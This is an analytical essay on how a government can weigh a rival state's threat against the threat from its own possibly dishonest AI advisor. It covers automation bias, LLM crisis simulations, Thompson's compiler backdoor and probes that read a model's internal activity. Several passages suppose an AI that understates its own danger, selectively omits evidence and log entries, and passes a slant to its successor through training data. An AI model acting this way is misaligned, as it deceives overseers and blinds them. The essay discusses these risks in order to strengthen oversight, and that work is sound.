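A shared source distorts the comparison when it pushes the two estimates apart. If it shifts both in the same direction by the same amount, the error cancels when the cabinet subtracts one estimate from the other, though it would remain in an average.

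| | Rival | AI | Which looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| True danger | 40 | 50 | The AI |
| The source adds 15 to both | 55 | 65 | The AI |
| The source adds 15 to the rival and takes 15 from the AI | 55 | 35 | The rival |

Suppose the AI is 10 points more threatening than the rival. If it exaggerates both threats by 15 points, the cabinet will still rank them correctly, although it may overspend on both. If it instead understates its own threat by 15 points and overstates the rival's by 15, it will appear 20 points less threatening than the rival. Errors of six points in those directions are enough to reverse the order.

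Officials who reviewed each estimate separately would have little reason to object, because with a standard deviation of 10, an error of 15 points or more occurs by chance about 13% of the time.

An AI with a stake in the result could overestimate one threat and underestimate the other, but so could an honest AI that investigates incidents. Suppose a border radar fails and its records are missing. If the AI blames the rival's hackers, the rival looks more dangerous and the AI looks less so. If it blames one of its own commands, the reverse happens. Any mistake about which of them was responsible moves the two threat estimates in opposite directions.

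*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) illustrates the problem on a small scale. It repeated an evaluation of a reading programme, using eight language models instead of people to score the pupils' essays. The model that agreed best with the human scores (a correlation of 0.73) gave only a modest estimate of the programme's effect, while another (0.65) gave the largest estimate of the eight. A model can agree well with people overall and still mark down one group's essays, which distorts the difference between the groups. For the same reason, a good average score across questions about the rival and the AI would not show that the AI correctly judges how the two threats compare.

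### A thick file on the rival and a thin one on the AI

The cabinet's file on the rival contains 200 pictures, dozens of intercepts and the names of the generals. Its file on the AI is one page listing three failures, none serious. Ministers can easily picture the rival's engineers bridging the river on Thursday night, but not an unspecified failure by the AI. Yet each detail added to an attack scenario makes that exact scenario less likely, while the vague possibility of AI failure covers every way the AI could fail.

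When there is little evidence about a threat, the estimate of that threat should have a wide margin of error rather than be low. A summary reporting a month without worrying log entries barely narrows that margin, because a misaligned AI could easily have produced the same summary. Clean working notes are weak evidence for the same reason.

More intelligence about the rival does little to make the comparison more accurate. Suppose the errors in the two threat estimates are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 for the rival and 20 for the AI. The error in the difference between them then has a standard deviation of about 22. Halving the rival error to 5 would reduce this only to about 21, and even perfect knowledge of the rival would leave it at 20. Halving the AI error instead would reduce it to about 14, though a frightened cabinet will probably still ask for more intelligence about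 the rival.

An AI may also give a low estimate of the dangers from AI without any intent to mislead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked human experts and experts simulated by a language model to estimate the values in a model of ransomware attacks. For quantities, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by up to 70%, which lowered the total estimated risk. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did, so a reader might have thought their lower estimates were more reliable.

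That comparison concerned criminals who misuse AI, not an AI with its own aims, and the human experts may have been wrong. Still, it gives the cabinet a reason to have people estimate the AI's danger separately before they read the AI's estimate.

### Distortion without a false statement

Officials who check whether the AI's statements are true can miss a slant in what it leaves out. Suppose that of the day's 40,000 satellite pictures, 400 show units loading ammunition, 400 show units returning to barracks, and the rest show nothing of interest. An even-handed selection of 200 would contain about 100 of each. If the AI instead passes on 160 pictures of units loading ammunition and 40 of units returning to barracks, the analysts see four signs of attack for every sign of calm. They could not learn the real proportion by examining those 200 pictures.

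One harmless-looking habit could distort both estimates. An AI that had learned to make its work look complete might omit pictures that complicated its draft and log entries that showed it had been careless. Omitting the log entries would make the AI look more trustworthy, and if the draft already leaned towards an attack, omitting the pictures would make the rival look more threatening.

Experiments on data analysis show that selection alone can produce a slant. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analysed the same data. They tried different analyses and then chose results that suited their personas. The ranges of results that opposing personas obtained overlapped a great deal, and the same data could support positive and negative answers without any major error of method. A reviewer who saw only one agent's final analysis might find nothing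 wrong with it, because the slant would show only in the analyses that the agent had tried and left out.

A more capable AI may not be safer in this respect. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to reach a correct conclusion from its ability to maintain it under pressure. Most benchmarks measure only the first, so an agency that buys the highest scorer might get a model whose conclusions shift more easily with the framing of the request.

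Timing can reverse a comparison in the same way. Suppose the rival's danger averages 40 over the year but reaches 55 during its annual exercises, when the AI reports it. The latest figure for the AI's own danger is 35, which was correct for the version the state used in spring, but the vendor has since replaced that version with one that should be rated 50. The cabinet compares 55 with 35. Both figures were correct when produced, but for a decision about the coming year, it should have compared 40 with 50.

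The timing of reports also affects the comparison. If an AI reports on the border every morning but on its own tests only every quarter, the rival will usually be at the top of the agenda. If a warning about the rival arrives on Monday, the cabinet votes on Tuesday and the test summary arrives on Friday, the cabinet will have considered only one danger when it voted, even though nobody withheld anything. Ministers can reduce this problem by setting the dates of both reports in advance and asking that they cover the same period.

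### How readily people defer to machines

The effect of these distortions depends on how much weight officials give the AI's figures. Suppose the officials' own judgment is perfect, and on their own they would put the rival at 40 and the AI at 50. If they give a weight *w* to the AI's slanted figures and 1 − *w* to their own, they arrive at 40 + 15*w* for the rival and 50 − 15*w* for the AI. The two are equal when *w* is one third, so officials who give the AI's figures more weight than that will wrongly rank the rival as the greater threat.

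Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good automated advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on these tendencies in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation was right.

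People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Reliance seems to increase with a little knowledge of AI before falling with more. People who had done well in the practice rounds also changed their answers less often. A change could be a correction or a mistake, so these rates show how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

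In a newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at mistakes directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier trials with AI advice, against 9.0% for the public. The advice was right in about half of those trials. In the trials where it was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment.

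Training may explain the difference, since cadets take courses on working with AI. But the cadets also did much better in the practice rounds and took the survey three years later than the other group. The study controlled for practice scores but not for every difference between the groups.

It also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures deserve less weight because the totals behind them roughly equal the number of all easier trials with AI advice. They therefore seem to include people who kept an answer that the AI had already agreed with.

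The cabinet is worse off than either group in one respect, because ministers who learn about the border from 200 selected pictures have no first answer of their own to defend. Everyone in these experiments looked at the aircraft and gave an answer before hearing the AI's. Kahn and colleagues also note that their design could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

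Evidence from other fields suggests that such errors are common enough to worry about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies of aviation and monitoring in which users overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if they had a favourable view of AI, or if correcting it took extra effort, as opening the other 39,800 pictures would.

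Experts also defer to AI. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites an Anthropic study in which expert analysts worked with AI agents that had been randomly assigned methods to favour. The analysts went along with the agent's preference in 86% of choices, such as which outcome to measure and which groups to compare, though some would have made the same choices anyway. These are choices about how to pose a question, and officials who ask an AI to compare two dangers may likewise let it decide what counts as danger. If the AI measures the rival by what the rival's army could do and itself by what it has done so far, the rival will nearly always look worse.

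People are more likely to defer to a system with a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

Telling officials to distrust the AI does not solve the problem. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after the crew rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. In 2003, by contrast, the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, which Horowitz and Kahn partly blame on the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The cabinet could make both mistakes at once by deferring to the AI about the rival while ignoring a true warning about the AI.

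### What the crisis simulations measure

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states to see how they behave. Most of these studies measure what a model does or recommends, not whether it judges a rival correctly. A model could overestimate a rival and still act with restraint, or judge it correctly and still attack.

The main exception is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which three models played 21 nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves. In each of the 329 turns, both sides assessed the situation in writing, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne also scored each one, with 0 for a return to the starting position, 125 for nuclear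 signalling, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out war, for example. He could then measure how far each forecast was from the opponent's actual move.

| Model | Average size of the miss | Average lean | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 8% |

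In these measurements, the models misjudged threats in different directions. A state that used GPT-5.2 would on average have expected a milder opponent than it got, and one that used Gemini would have expected a harsher one. Claude's average error was close to zero because its overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled over many turns, but its typical miss was still 85 points.

Some of the difference between models may come from their opponents, since Gemini had to forecast itself in only one game, while the others often had to forecast Gemini. The scores are also Payne's own, so 43 points may mean much more at the bottom of the ladder than near the top. And we can't tell from 21 games between since-replaced models how an AI would read a real government.

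An accurate reading of an opponent's past can still lead to a wrong forecast, as happened in one of the games. GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, often threatening more than it did. Gemini noted the pattern and forecast a conventional attack for turn 19. But GPT-5.2 faced certain defeat at turn 20 and chose a broad nuclear campaign, which a random accident in the game then turned into all-out war. Gemini's forecast failed because the deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to gain.

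The same change of behaviour would mislead anyone estimating the danger of GPT-5.2 itself. Its average action scored 78 in games without a deadline and 200 in games with one. An official who had watched only the games without a deadline would have thought it the mildest of the three models.

Other studies examine only the models' actions and advice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation of eight nations run by language models, in which the model that had not been trained on human feedback escalated most. The paper lists predicting an adversary's moves among the future uses of such models, but describes interpreting the adversary's intentions as work that needs human insight.

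*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that the models it tested, all now old, often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) studied which targets models chose in a simulated war, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) examined how they tend to approach escalation and arms control.

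In the August 2026 experiment reported in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models received the same history of a dispute between two invented countries and chose one move, from doing nothing to launching nuclear weapons. Only the language of the prompt varied, and the paper's subtitle advises asking in Japanese. The language carries no information about the enemy, so if a model's move changes with the language, its recommendation depends on more than the threat. That change doesn't show whether the model's assessment of the threat also changed.

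Two further studies are closer to assessment, although they aren't simulations. *Poli-Bias* (2026) asks models to analyse international conflicts and varies the countries involved, to test whether a model judges the same conduct as more serious, or assigns blame differently, when another country is responsible. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) keeps the text of a policy fixed and changes only the foreign actor who supports it. Gemini rated policies much lower when they had certain backers, even on an economic question. An agency could easily adapt this method by describing the same troop movements to its AI twice, once as the rival's and once as an ally's.

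None of these studies asked a model to weigh a rival's danger against its own, so the comparison the cabinet needs has not been measured directly. The models in Payne's games rated their own forecasting skill, sometimes accurately. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had not turned its awareness of uncertainty into better predictions, then continued as before. But a model that can judge its own skill may still be a poor judge of its own aims.

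### When acting on an estimate makes it come true

The analysis so far has treated the rival's danger as fixed, but a real rival reacts to what the state does. If the cabinet sends troops to the border because of an inflated estimate, the rival may send more of its own, increasing the real danger before the next estimate.

Suppose the rival's danger starts at 40 points, the AI always overestimates it by 15 points, and the cabinet matches its mobilisation to the AI's estimate. Each point of mobilisation above 40 adds 0.6 points to the rival's danger the following month.

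| Month | True danger from the rival | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 |
| 2 | 49 | 64 |
| 3 | 54 | 69 |
| 4 | 58 | 73 |
| Eventually | 63 | 78 |

The AI's first estimate of 55 was wrong when the AI made it, but by the third month it is almost exactly right, and the clerk who keeps the AI's record could now mark it as an early warning. Worse, by acting on its belief that the rival was the greater danger, the cabinet has made that belief true, since the rival is now more dangerous than the AI, whose danger is still 50.

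This is harder to correct than the other distortions, because honest outside evidence would seem to support the AI. The military attaché would visit the border in the third month and correctly report that the rival was dangerous. But the cabinet needs to know how dangerous the rival would have been if the state had not mobilised, which nobody can observe.

AI systems may not raise the problem without prompting. Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks in which past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. In child welfare, for example, a family that received help after an investigation may do better afterwards, so the records make similar families look safe to leave alone. The models had to write code to predict what would happen without intervention. The table shows how often their code accounted for the effect of past decisions when the prompt didn't hint at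 it.

| Setting | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

Prompts that spelled out the target, the assumption and the method brought the rate to 99–100%, and the newer models needed only a simple description of how decisions affect outcomes. Success therefore depends largely on how the prompt is written. Without a hint, though, 57% of the newer models' answers on child welfare mentioned the problem in the explanation but failed to deal with it in the code, so an official who read only the explanation would have thought the analysis sound.

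The standard remedy in such tasks is to learn from cases where nobody intervened. A health service has thousands of these, while a state with one hostile neighbour may have none. Its archives might still show how the neighbour behaved in earlier years when the state did not respond to the exercises.

A rival may also back down, rather than be provoked, when it sees the state mobilise, and a correct alarm will then look false. If the true danger was 55 and mobilisation lowered it to 40, the clerk would wrongly mark the AI's warning as an exaggeration. The cabinet therefore cannot judge the AI's accuracy from what happened next unless it has some idea of how the rival responds to pressure.

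Players in Payne's games sometimes de-escalated and sometimes escalated. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only about 25% of the time. In 86% of games, at least one random accident made a move more aggressive than the player had chosen. Only that player knew it was an accident, so the opponent had to respond to what looked like a deliberate step. In one game, Claude recognised that "rational defensive actions appear as aggressive preparations" and de-escalated. In another, it described the spiral just as clearly and then escalated sharply.

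Writers on AI rivalry fear a similar spiral between governments. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is close to a breakthrough, when China is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. American sabotage could then lead to retaliation. If each side expects the other to strike on such evidence, each has a reason to strike first. The scenario is hypothetical, and the article gives equal weight to the danger of missing a real breakthrough.

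The American atomic bomb programme is a related case, in which acting on a mistaken fear of one enemy strengthened another. Many of the scientists who pressed for the bomb feared that Germany was building one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* recounts that Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, and argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly without stealing the results of the American programme. The article also accepts that the scientists were right to go ahead in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany, so even a decision that is reasonable on the evidence can create part of the danger that later seems to justify it.

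### Would competing agencies correct the comparison?

An official might reply that rivalry between government agencies already provides a remedy. The army, the foreign ministry and the intelligence service want different things, so each has a reason to expose the others' exaggerations. Some officials in the running case also already distrust the AI.

Competition produces dissent. In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. The US Army and Navy disagreed, and they were closer to the truth. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the official estimate in 1961 was that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, when the United States had about forty. But the government had sidelined the dissenters and rushed to build missiles, and it kept the real figures secret for years. The error came out too late to affect the decision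 to build, but a cabinet with a single source can't count on such an error coming out at all.

The cabinet also needs dissent about both dangers. In the reversal example, suppose debate among the agencies fully corrects the estimate for the rival, from 55 to 40. The rival still looks more dangerous than the AI, which remains at 35. Correcting only the estimate for the AI, from 35 to 50, doesn't change the ranking either, because the rival remains at 55. Most states have several agencies that study the rival and perhaps one small office that studies the AI, so competition will probably correct the estimate for the rival more than the estimate for the AI.

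If all the agencies work from the same 200 pictures, they can dispute what the pictures mean but not what the AI left out. Competing analyses still have some value. A cabinet could have one team argue that the rival is less dangerous than estimated and another that the AI is more dangerous. If both teams can build a sound case from the same material, ministers will know that the ranking depends on choices of method. The teams could use AI agents with opposing personas, as long as people read all the analyses and not only the ones the agents select.

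Competing agencies may do more good by exaggerating than by correcting each other. If the army overstates the rival's threat by 15 points to protect its budget, and the office that tests the AI overstates the AI's threat by 15 to protect its own, the cabinet sees 55 and 65 instead of 40 and 50 and still ranks the two threats correctly. This works only if both agencies can get the cabinet's attention, and a testing office with eight staff is unlikely to raise alarm as effectively as an army.

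## Outside evidence that can break the circle

To find out what the suspect AI left out, the cabinet needs someone who can get the facts without relying on it to supply, select or interpret the evidence.

Many apparent checks meet only part of this requirement. A linguist who plays an original recording doesn't need the AI's translation, but if the AI chose the recording, she doesn't know what is in the ones it left out. An analyst who draws pictures at random from the archive avoids the AI's selection, but is still exposed to its interpretation if the screen shows the AI's caption beside each picture.

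### What one separate source adds

In the earlier example, one alarm left the cabinet with a 0.52 probability that the rival is dangerous and a 0.46 probability that the AI is honest. Suppose the embassy's military attaché, who has not read the AI's estimate, now sends a report based on what she has seen herself. She is right 80% of the time, whether the rival is dangerous or harmless, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. The cabinet multiplies each of the four earlier products by the chance that she would send that report in that case.

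| Rival | AI | After the alarm | She confirms it | She contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Honest | 0.1890 | × 0.8 = 0.1512 | × 0.2 = 0.0378 |
| Dangerous | Dishonest | 0.0855 | × 0.8 = 0.0684 | × 0.2 = 0.0171 |
| Harmless | Honest | 0.0490 | × 0.2 = 0.0098 | × 0.8 = 0.0392 |
| Harmless | Dishonest | 0.1995 | × 0.2 = 0.0399 | × 0.8 = 0.1596 |
| Total | | 0.5230 | 0.2693 | 0.2537 |

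If she confirms the alarm, the probability of danger is (0.1512 + 0.0684) ÷ 0.2693 ≈ 0.82, and the probability that the AI is honest is (0.1512 + 0.0098) ÷ 0.2693 ≈ 0.60. If she contradicts it, they fall to about 0.22 and 0.30.

Her report is only about the rival, but it should also change what the cabinet thinks of the AI. The cabinet learns far more from it than from further alarms by the AI, since ten alarms in a row left the estimated danger at about 0.50.

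| How often the attaché is right | Danger if she confirms | Honesty if she confirms | Danger if she contradicts | Honesty if she contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The last row matches the earlier result for alarms that events confirm or refute, so even an attaché who was never wrong could not bring the probability that the AI is honest back to 0.70. Such a check can discredit the AI much more than it can clear it. To clear the AI, the cabinet needs cases in which a dishonest AI would have reported something different.

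### How a novice can choose between experts

If the attaché contradicts the AI, the cabinet has to decide how much to believe each of them. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) considers this problem for a novice who hears two experts disagree and cannot judge the subject himself. It lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts, the experts' interests, and their past records.

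Some of these kinds of evidence work badly for an AI. A novice who cannot follow an argument may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other has no reply. Goldman accepts this as an inconclusive sign of expertise, but warns that quick and smooth answers can come from practice at debating. An AI answers quickly and smoothly on every subject, so its fluency is almost no evidence of expertise. Third-party appraisals include credentials, and an AI's nearest equivalent is its test results, but other AI models may have graded those tests.

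Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The cabinet can likewise ask whether career or budget interests might bias the attaché. It can't easily do this for the AI, because the AI's objective is itself in doubt.

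Goldman's treatment of agreement is the most useful part for the cabinet. Suppose the AI has reported danger. The attaché's agreement is additional evidence only if

Pr(she agrees | the danger is real) > Pr(she agrees | the danger is not real),

where both probabilities take the AI's report as given. A guru's followers fail this condition, because they repeat whatever the guru believes, true or false. They add nothing to his word, even if he is usually right and there are a thousand of them.

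An attaché who reads the AI's estimate each morning may be somewhere between a follower and an independent witness. Suppose she repeats the AI half the time and otherwise reports what she has seen, with her usual 80% accuracy. After an alarm, she reports danger 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. Her agreement then raises the probability of danger only to 0.62, the same as agreement from an independent witness who is right 60% of the time.

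Her disagreement still counts in full, because she can contradict the AI only when she has looked for herself. The danger therefore still falls to 0.22. The same holds for anyone who sometimes copies the AI, including a tired analyst or another AI trained partly on its output. Officials who aren't sure how independent a source is can discount its agreement heavily and still take its objections seriously.

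Goldman also allows for a source that starts from the first expert's view without merely copying it. A linguist may read the AI's translation, think of three ways it could be wrong, rule them out by listening to the tape, and agree. Her agreement counts as evidence because she would probably have caught a mistake.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle is not generally true and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower might add evidence, for example, by having chosen well whom to follow. If the attaché started copying the AI only after months of comparing its claims with what she saw, her decision to copy it is evidence in its favour. The cabinet would then be relying on those months of comparison, which were an outside check.

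Goldman thinks that past records may be the novice's best evidence, and that someone with no expertise can judge them. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see the answer. A novice can then confirm that an astronomer knew it in advance. Officials can do the same by sealing the AI's forecasts and having people open them after the event. This works for a forecast that a bridge will go up on Thursday, but less well for a forecast of an attack, because the state may have provoked or prevented the attack by acting on the forecast.

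*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes a choice between trying to judge the issue and trying to judge the experts. Goldman and his successors chose the second because experts know so much more than novices. The cabinet is in one way better off than Goldman's novice, because the state's linguists and analysts can judge a single recording perfectly well. Much of the AI's advantage over them is that it can get through more material.

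### Raw data and human agents

People can check the AI's choice of pictures by looking at a random sample themselves. In the earlier example, the day's 40,000 pictures included 400 of units loading ammunition and 400 of units returning to barracks, but the AI forwarded four times as many of the first kind. A random sample of 1,000 pictures would contain about ten of each. If the true ratio were four to one, as the AI's selection suggests, a sample with 20 relevant pictures would have less than a 0.3% chance of including ten or fewer of units loading ammunition. A few analysts could therefore expose the slant in a day or two.

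This sample can reveal a slanted proportion but will probably miss a rare item. If one picture out of 40,000 shows the rival's missile crews going on leave, analysts who look at 1,000 will miss it 97.5% of the time. The method also fails if the AI draws the sample or decides which pictures enter the archive.

Old raw data can be as valuable as new. From the late 1940s, the Soviet Union built deep underground command posts near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, for its leaders to use in wartime. Bruce (2020) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* that the builders disguised them as research facilities, and that a US Air Force group exposed their purpose in the early 1980s by looking for anomalies and changes across ten years of satellite pictures. Keeping the disguise consistent for a decade was much harder than making any one picture look right. A state that keeps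 only the AI's summaries, and not the raw data, permanently loses the ability to make this kind of check.

Human agents can sometimes report what satellites can't show, such as what a general said at dinner. But they may invent their reports, as Curveball did, or take direction from the other side, as Zhomov did from the KGB. A lying agent can still be a useful check on the AI if the AI had nothing to do with his lies, because the two will eventually contradict each other. However, a rival that has tampered with the AI could also send an agent to agree with it.

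Reports from human agents may also stop being independent of AI. *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in *Studies in Intelligence*, reports that advanced AI is already changing the work of officers who recruit and run agents. If the suspect AI suggests whom to recruit, drafts the questions and summarises the answers, the agent's information reaches the cabinet through the same AI as the intercepts.

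An agency therefore has to deliberately keep some reading free of AI. According to *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows*, the CIA plans to put AI tools on all its analytic platforms. That may well be right for most of its work, but an analyst who has used such a tool all year may have no way to read the raw traffic without it. Reading it takes more than translation. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, describes the core of analysts' work as forming hypotheses, judging between competing interpretations and bringing out dissent. People who only correct the AI's drafts may lose practice in all three.

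### Questions, admissions and a second AI

Officials can also ask the AI questions they already know the answers to, but a patient, dishonest AI could pass any number of these tests, as the case of the fifty correct answers showed. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, distinguishes trust in someone's performance, which concerns whether they are capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. Correct translations support the first kind of trust, but the cabinet's doubt is largely about the second.

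Test questions are more informative when they resemble the questions officials need answered, such as what an army intends to do. The state knows the purpose of its own army's exercises, so officials could take radio traffic from one held last spring, change the names and places, and ask the AI whether this army is about to attack. If the AI called every such exercise an invasion, officials would learn that its judgments were unreliable. The test fails if the AI recognises the disguised army, or if it would slant its answers only about the real rival.

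Reports against interest take less effort to use, since officials need only notice them, but they depend on knowing what the AI's interest is. An admission can also seem to go against that interest when it doesn't. Pfaff, who argues that AI cannot think, observes that a language model asked whether it can reason will answer that it generates patterns but cannot generate new knowledge. The answer is modest, but relying on it still means trusting the AI's account of itself. A model may answer this way because its training rewarded humility, whatever it can do, and an AI with something to hide would lose nothing by being underestimated.

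Specific admissions, such as the one in the AI's notes about an omitted picture, are more useful because an analyst can check them without trusting the AI.

People cannot read the other 39,800 pictures, but an AI from another developer can. Different models often share mistakes, so its agreement should count for less, as it would from an attaché who copies. Where the two AIs disagree, a person can look at the disputed picture. Computer scientists have worked out in detail, for a simpler kind of program, how different the second system has to be and in what respects.

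### The compiler that hid its own flaw

A compiler translates the source code people write into an executable that a computer can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how to hide a flaw in a compiler so that nobody could find it by reading source code.

Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, changed the compiler to recognise the Unix login program and add a secret password whenever it compiled that program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen this change, so he added another, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and put both changes back in. He compiled this version once, installed the result, and deleted both changes from the source. The source code of both programs was then clean, but each newly compiled compiler still contained both changes.

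Recompiling did not help, because the only tool for recompiling was the corrupted compiler. The cabinet would face a similar problem if it asked its AI to write the training examples for the AI's replacement. People could read every example and find nothing wrong, and the new system might still inherit the old one's slant.

Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed Thompson's trial of the attack at Bell Labs. Wheeler (2010) states in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that nobody ever detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes by thaliaarchi that link to online discussions, reports that a colleague noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. If so, a small bug exposed the attack, and a more careful attacker would have avoided that bug.

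Diverse double-compiling does not depend on such luck. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proves that the method works under stated assumptions and credits the idea to a short 1998 posting by Henry Spencer. The simplest case involves a suspect compiler that supposedly compiled itself, its published source code, and a second compiler from elsewhere.

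1. The second compiler compiles the suspect's source code. The resulting program differs from the suspect byte by byte, because the two compilers translate differently. But if the source code is accurate, it does the same job.
2. That new program compiles the same source code again. Since it does the same job as an honest version of the suspect, it should produce exactly the same output.
3. A trusted tool compares this output with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

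The suspect compiler never runs during these steps, so it cannot reinsert its hidden changes. If the two files match, the suspect contains nothing that its source code doesn't show. If they differ, either something is hidden or one of the assumptions is false. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a large one widely used in industry and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted.

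The second compiler can be slow, lack most features and even contain malicious code of its own, as long as that code doesn't affect this one task. Its origin matters more than its quality. Ideally, it was never compiled with the suspect compiler and also predates it, since nobody could easily have planted code in it to recognise a program that didn't yet exist.

The faction would do better to choose a second AI by these conditions than by the highest score. A weaker model would be a better check than a stronger one if its developers finished it before the suspect AI existed, so that none of the suspect's output was in its training data, and kept an unaltered copy.

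The rest of the method does not carry over. An AI of this kind has no source code that specifies what it will do. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can read them as instructions. A developer that had kept complete records and controlled every source of randomness could in principle repeat the training and compare the numbers. A match would be good evidence that nobody had altered the model after training. It would not rule out misalignment, because a training process that produces a misaligned model would produce it again.

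Comparing answers is also much weaker than comparing files. Two honest analysts can disagree about a rival, so a mismatch does not prove that either AI is at fault. The AIs may also agree because they made the same mistake. Wheeler faced a version of this objection based on an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programs that different people had written to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. He replied that two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-copying attack by accident, and that his method only has to work on one pair of inputs. Neither reply helps the cabinet, because similar training could give two AIs the same slant without anyone intending it, and the cabinet asks a new question every week.

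### Getting at what the AI already knows

Another approach is to look inside the suspect AI. Suppose it reports that the rival's lorries are full, but its forecasts of their speed and fuel use would be right only if the lorries were empty. The AI has then in effect worked out that they are empty. The problem of getting an AI to report what it internally treats as true is called eliciting latent knowledge.

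The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, set out the problem in 2021 using an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI might predict the whole theft correctly while the people saw nothing wrong. The people would like to train part of the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

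People can mark the reporter's answers only in cases where they know what happened. In those cases, a reporter that tells them what the AI knows gives the same answers as one that tells them what a person watching the camera would believe, so both get full marks in training. Their answers differ only when the camera is misleading, which is exactly when people need the answer. A cabinet that trains its AI on reports that officials have marked right or wrong has the same problem, since it may be teaching the AI to predict how officials will mark its reports.

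Researchers have since tried to read the answer from the model's internal activity. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched for a pattern that gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, as a measure of truth should. They didn't need answers labeled true or false, and the pattern was often somewhat more accurate than asking the model. But a year later, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that other patterns pass the same test, such as one that tracks the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt, so the method could not separate what is true from what a character believes.

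Tests on models with a known fault went better. In 2023 Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They then trained probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, on questions the models answered truthfully. When "Bob" appeared and the model gave the wrong answer, the probes could usually find the right one. In 2025 Apollo Research trained a probe on simple lies a model told on instruction. The probe caught most of the deception in more realistic scenarios.

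By 2026 such tools were in practical use, for instance in Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, but they had not solved the problem.

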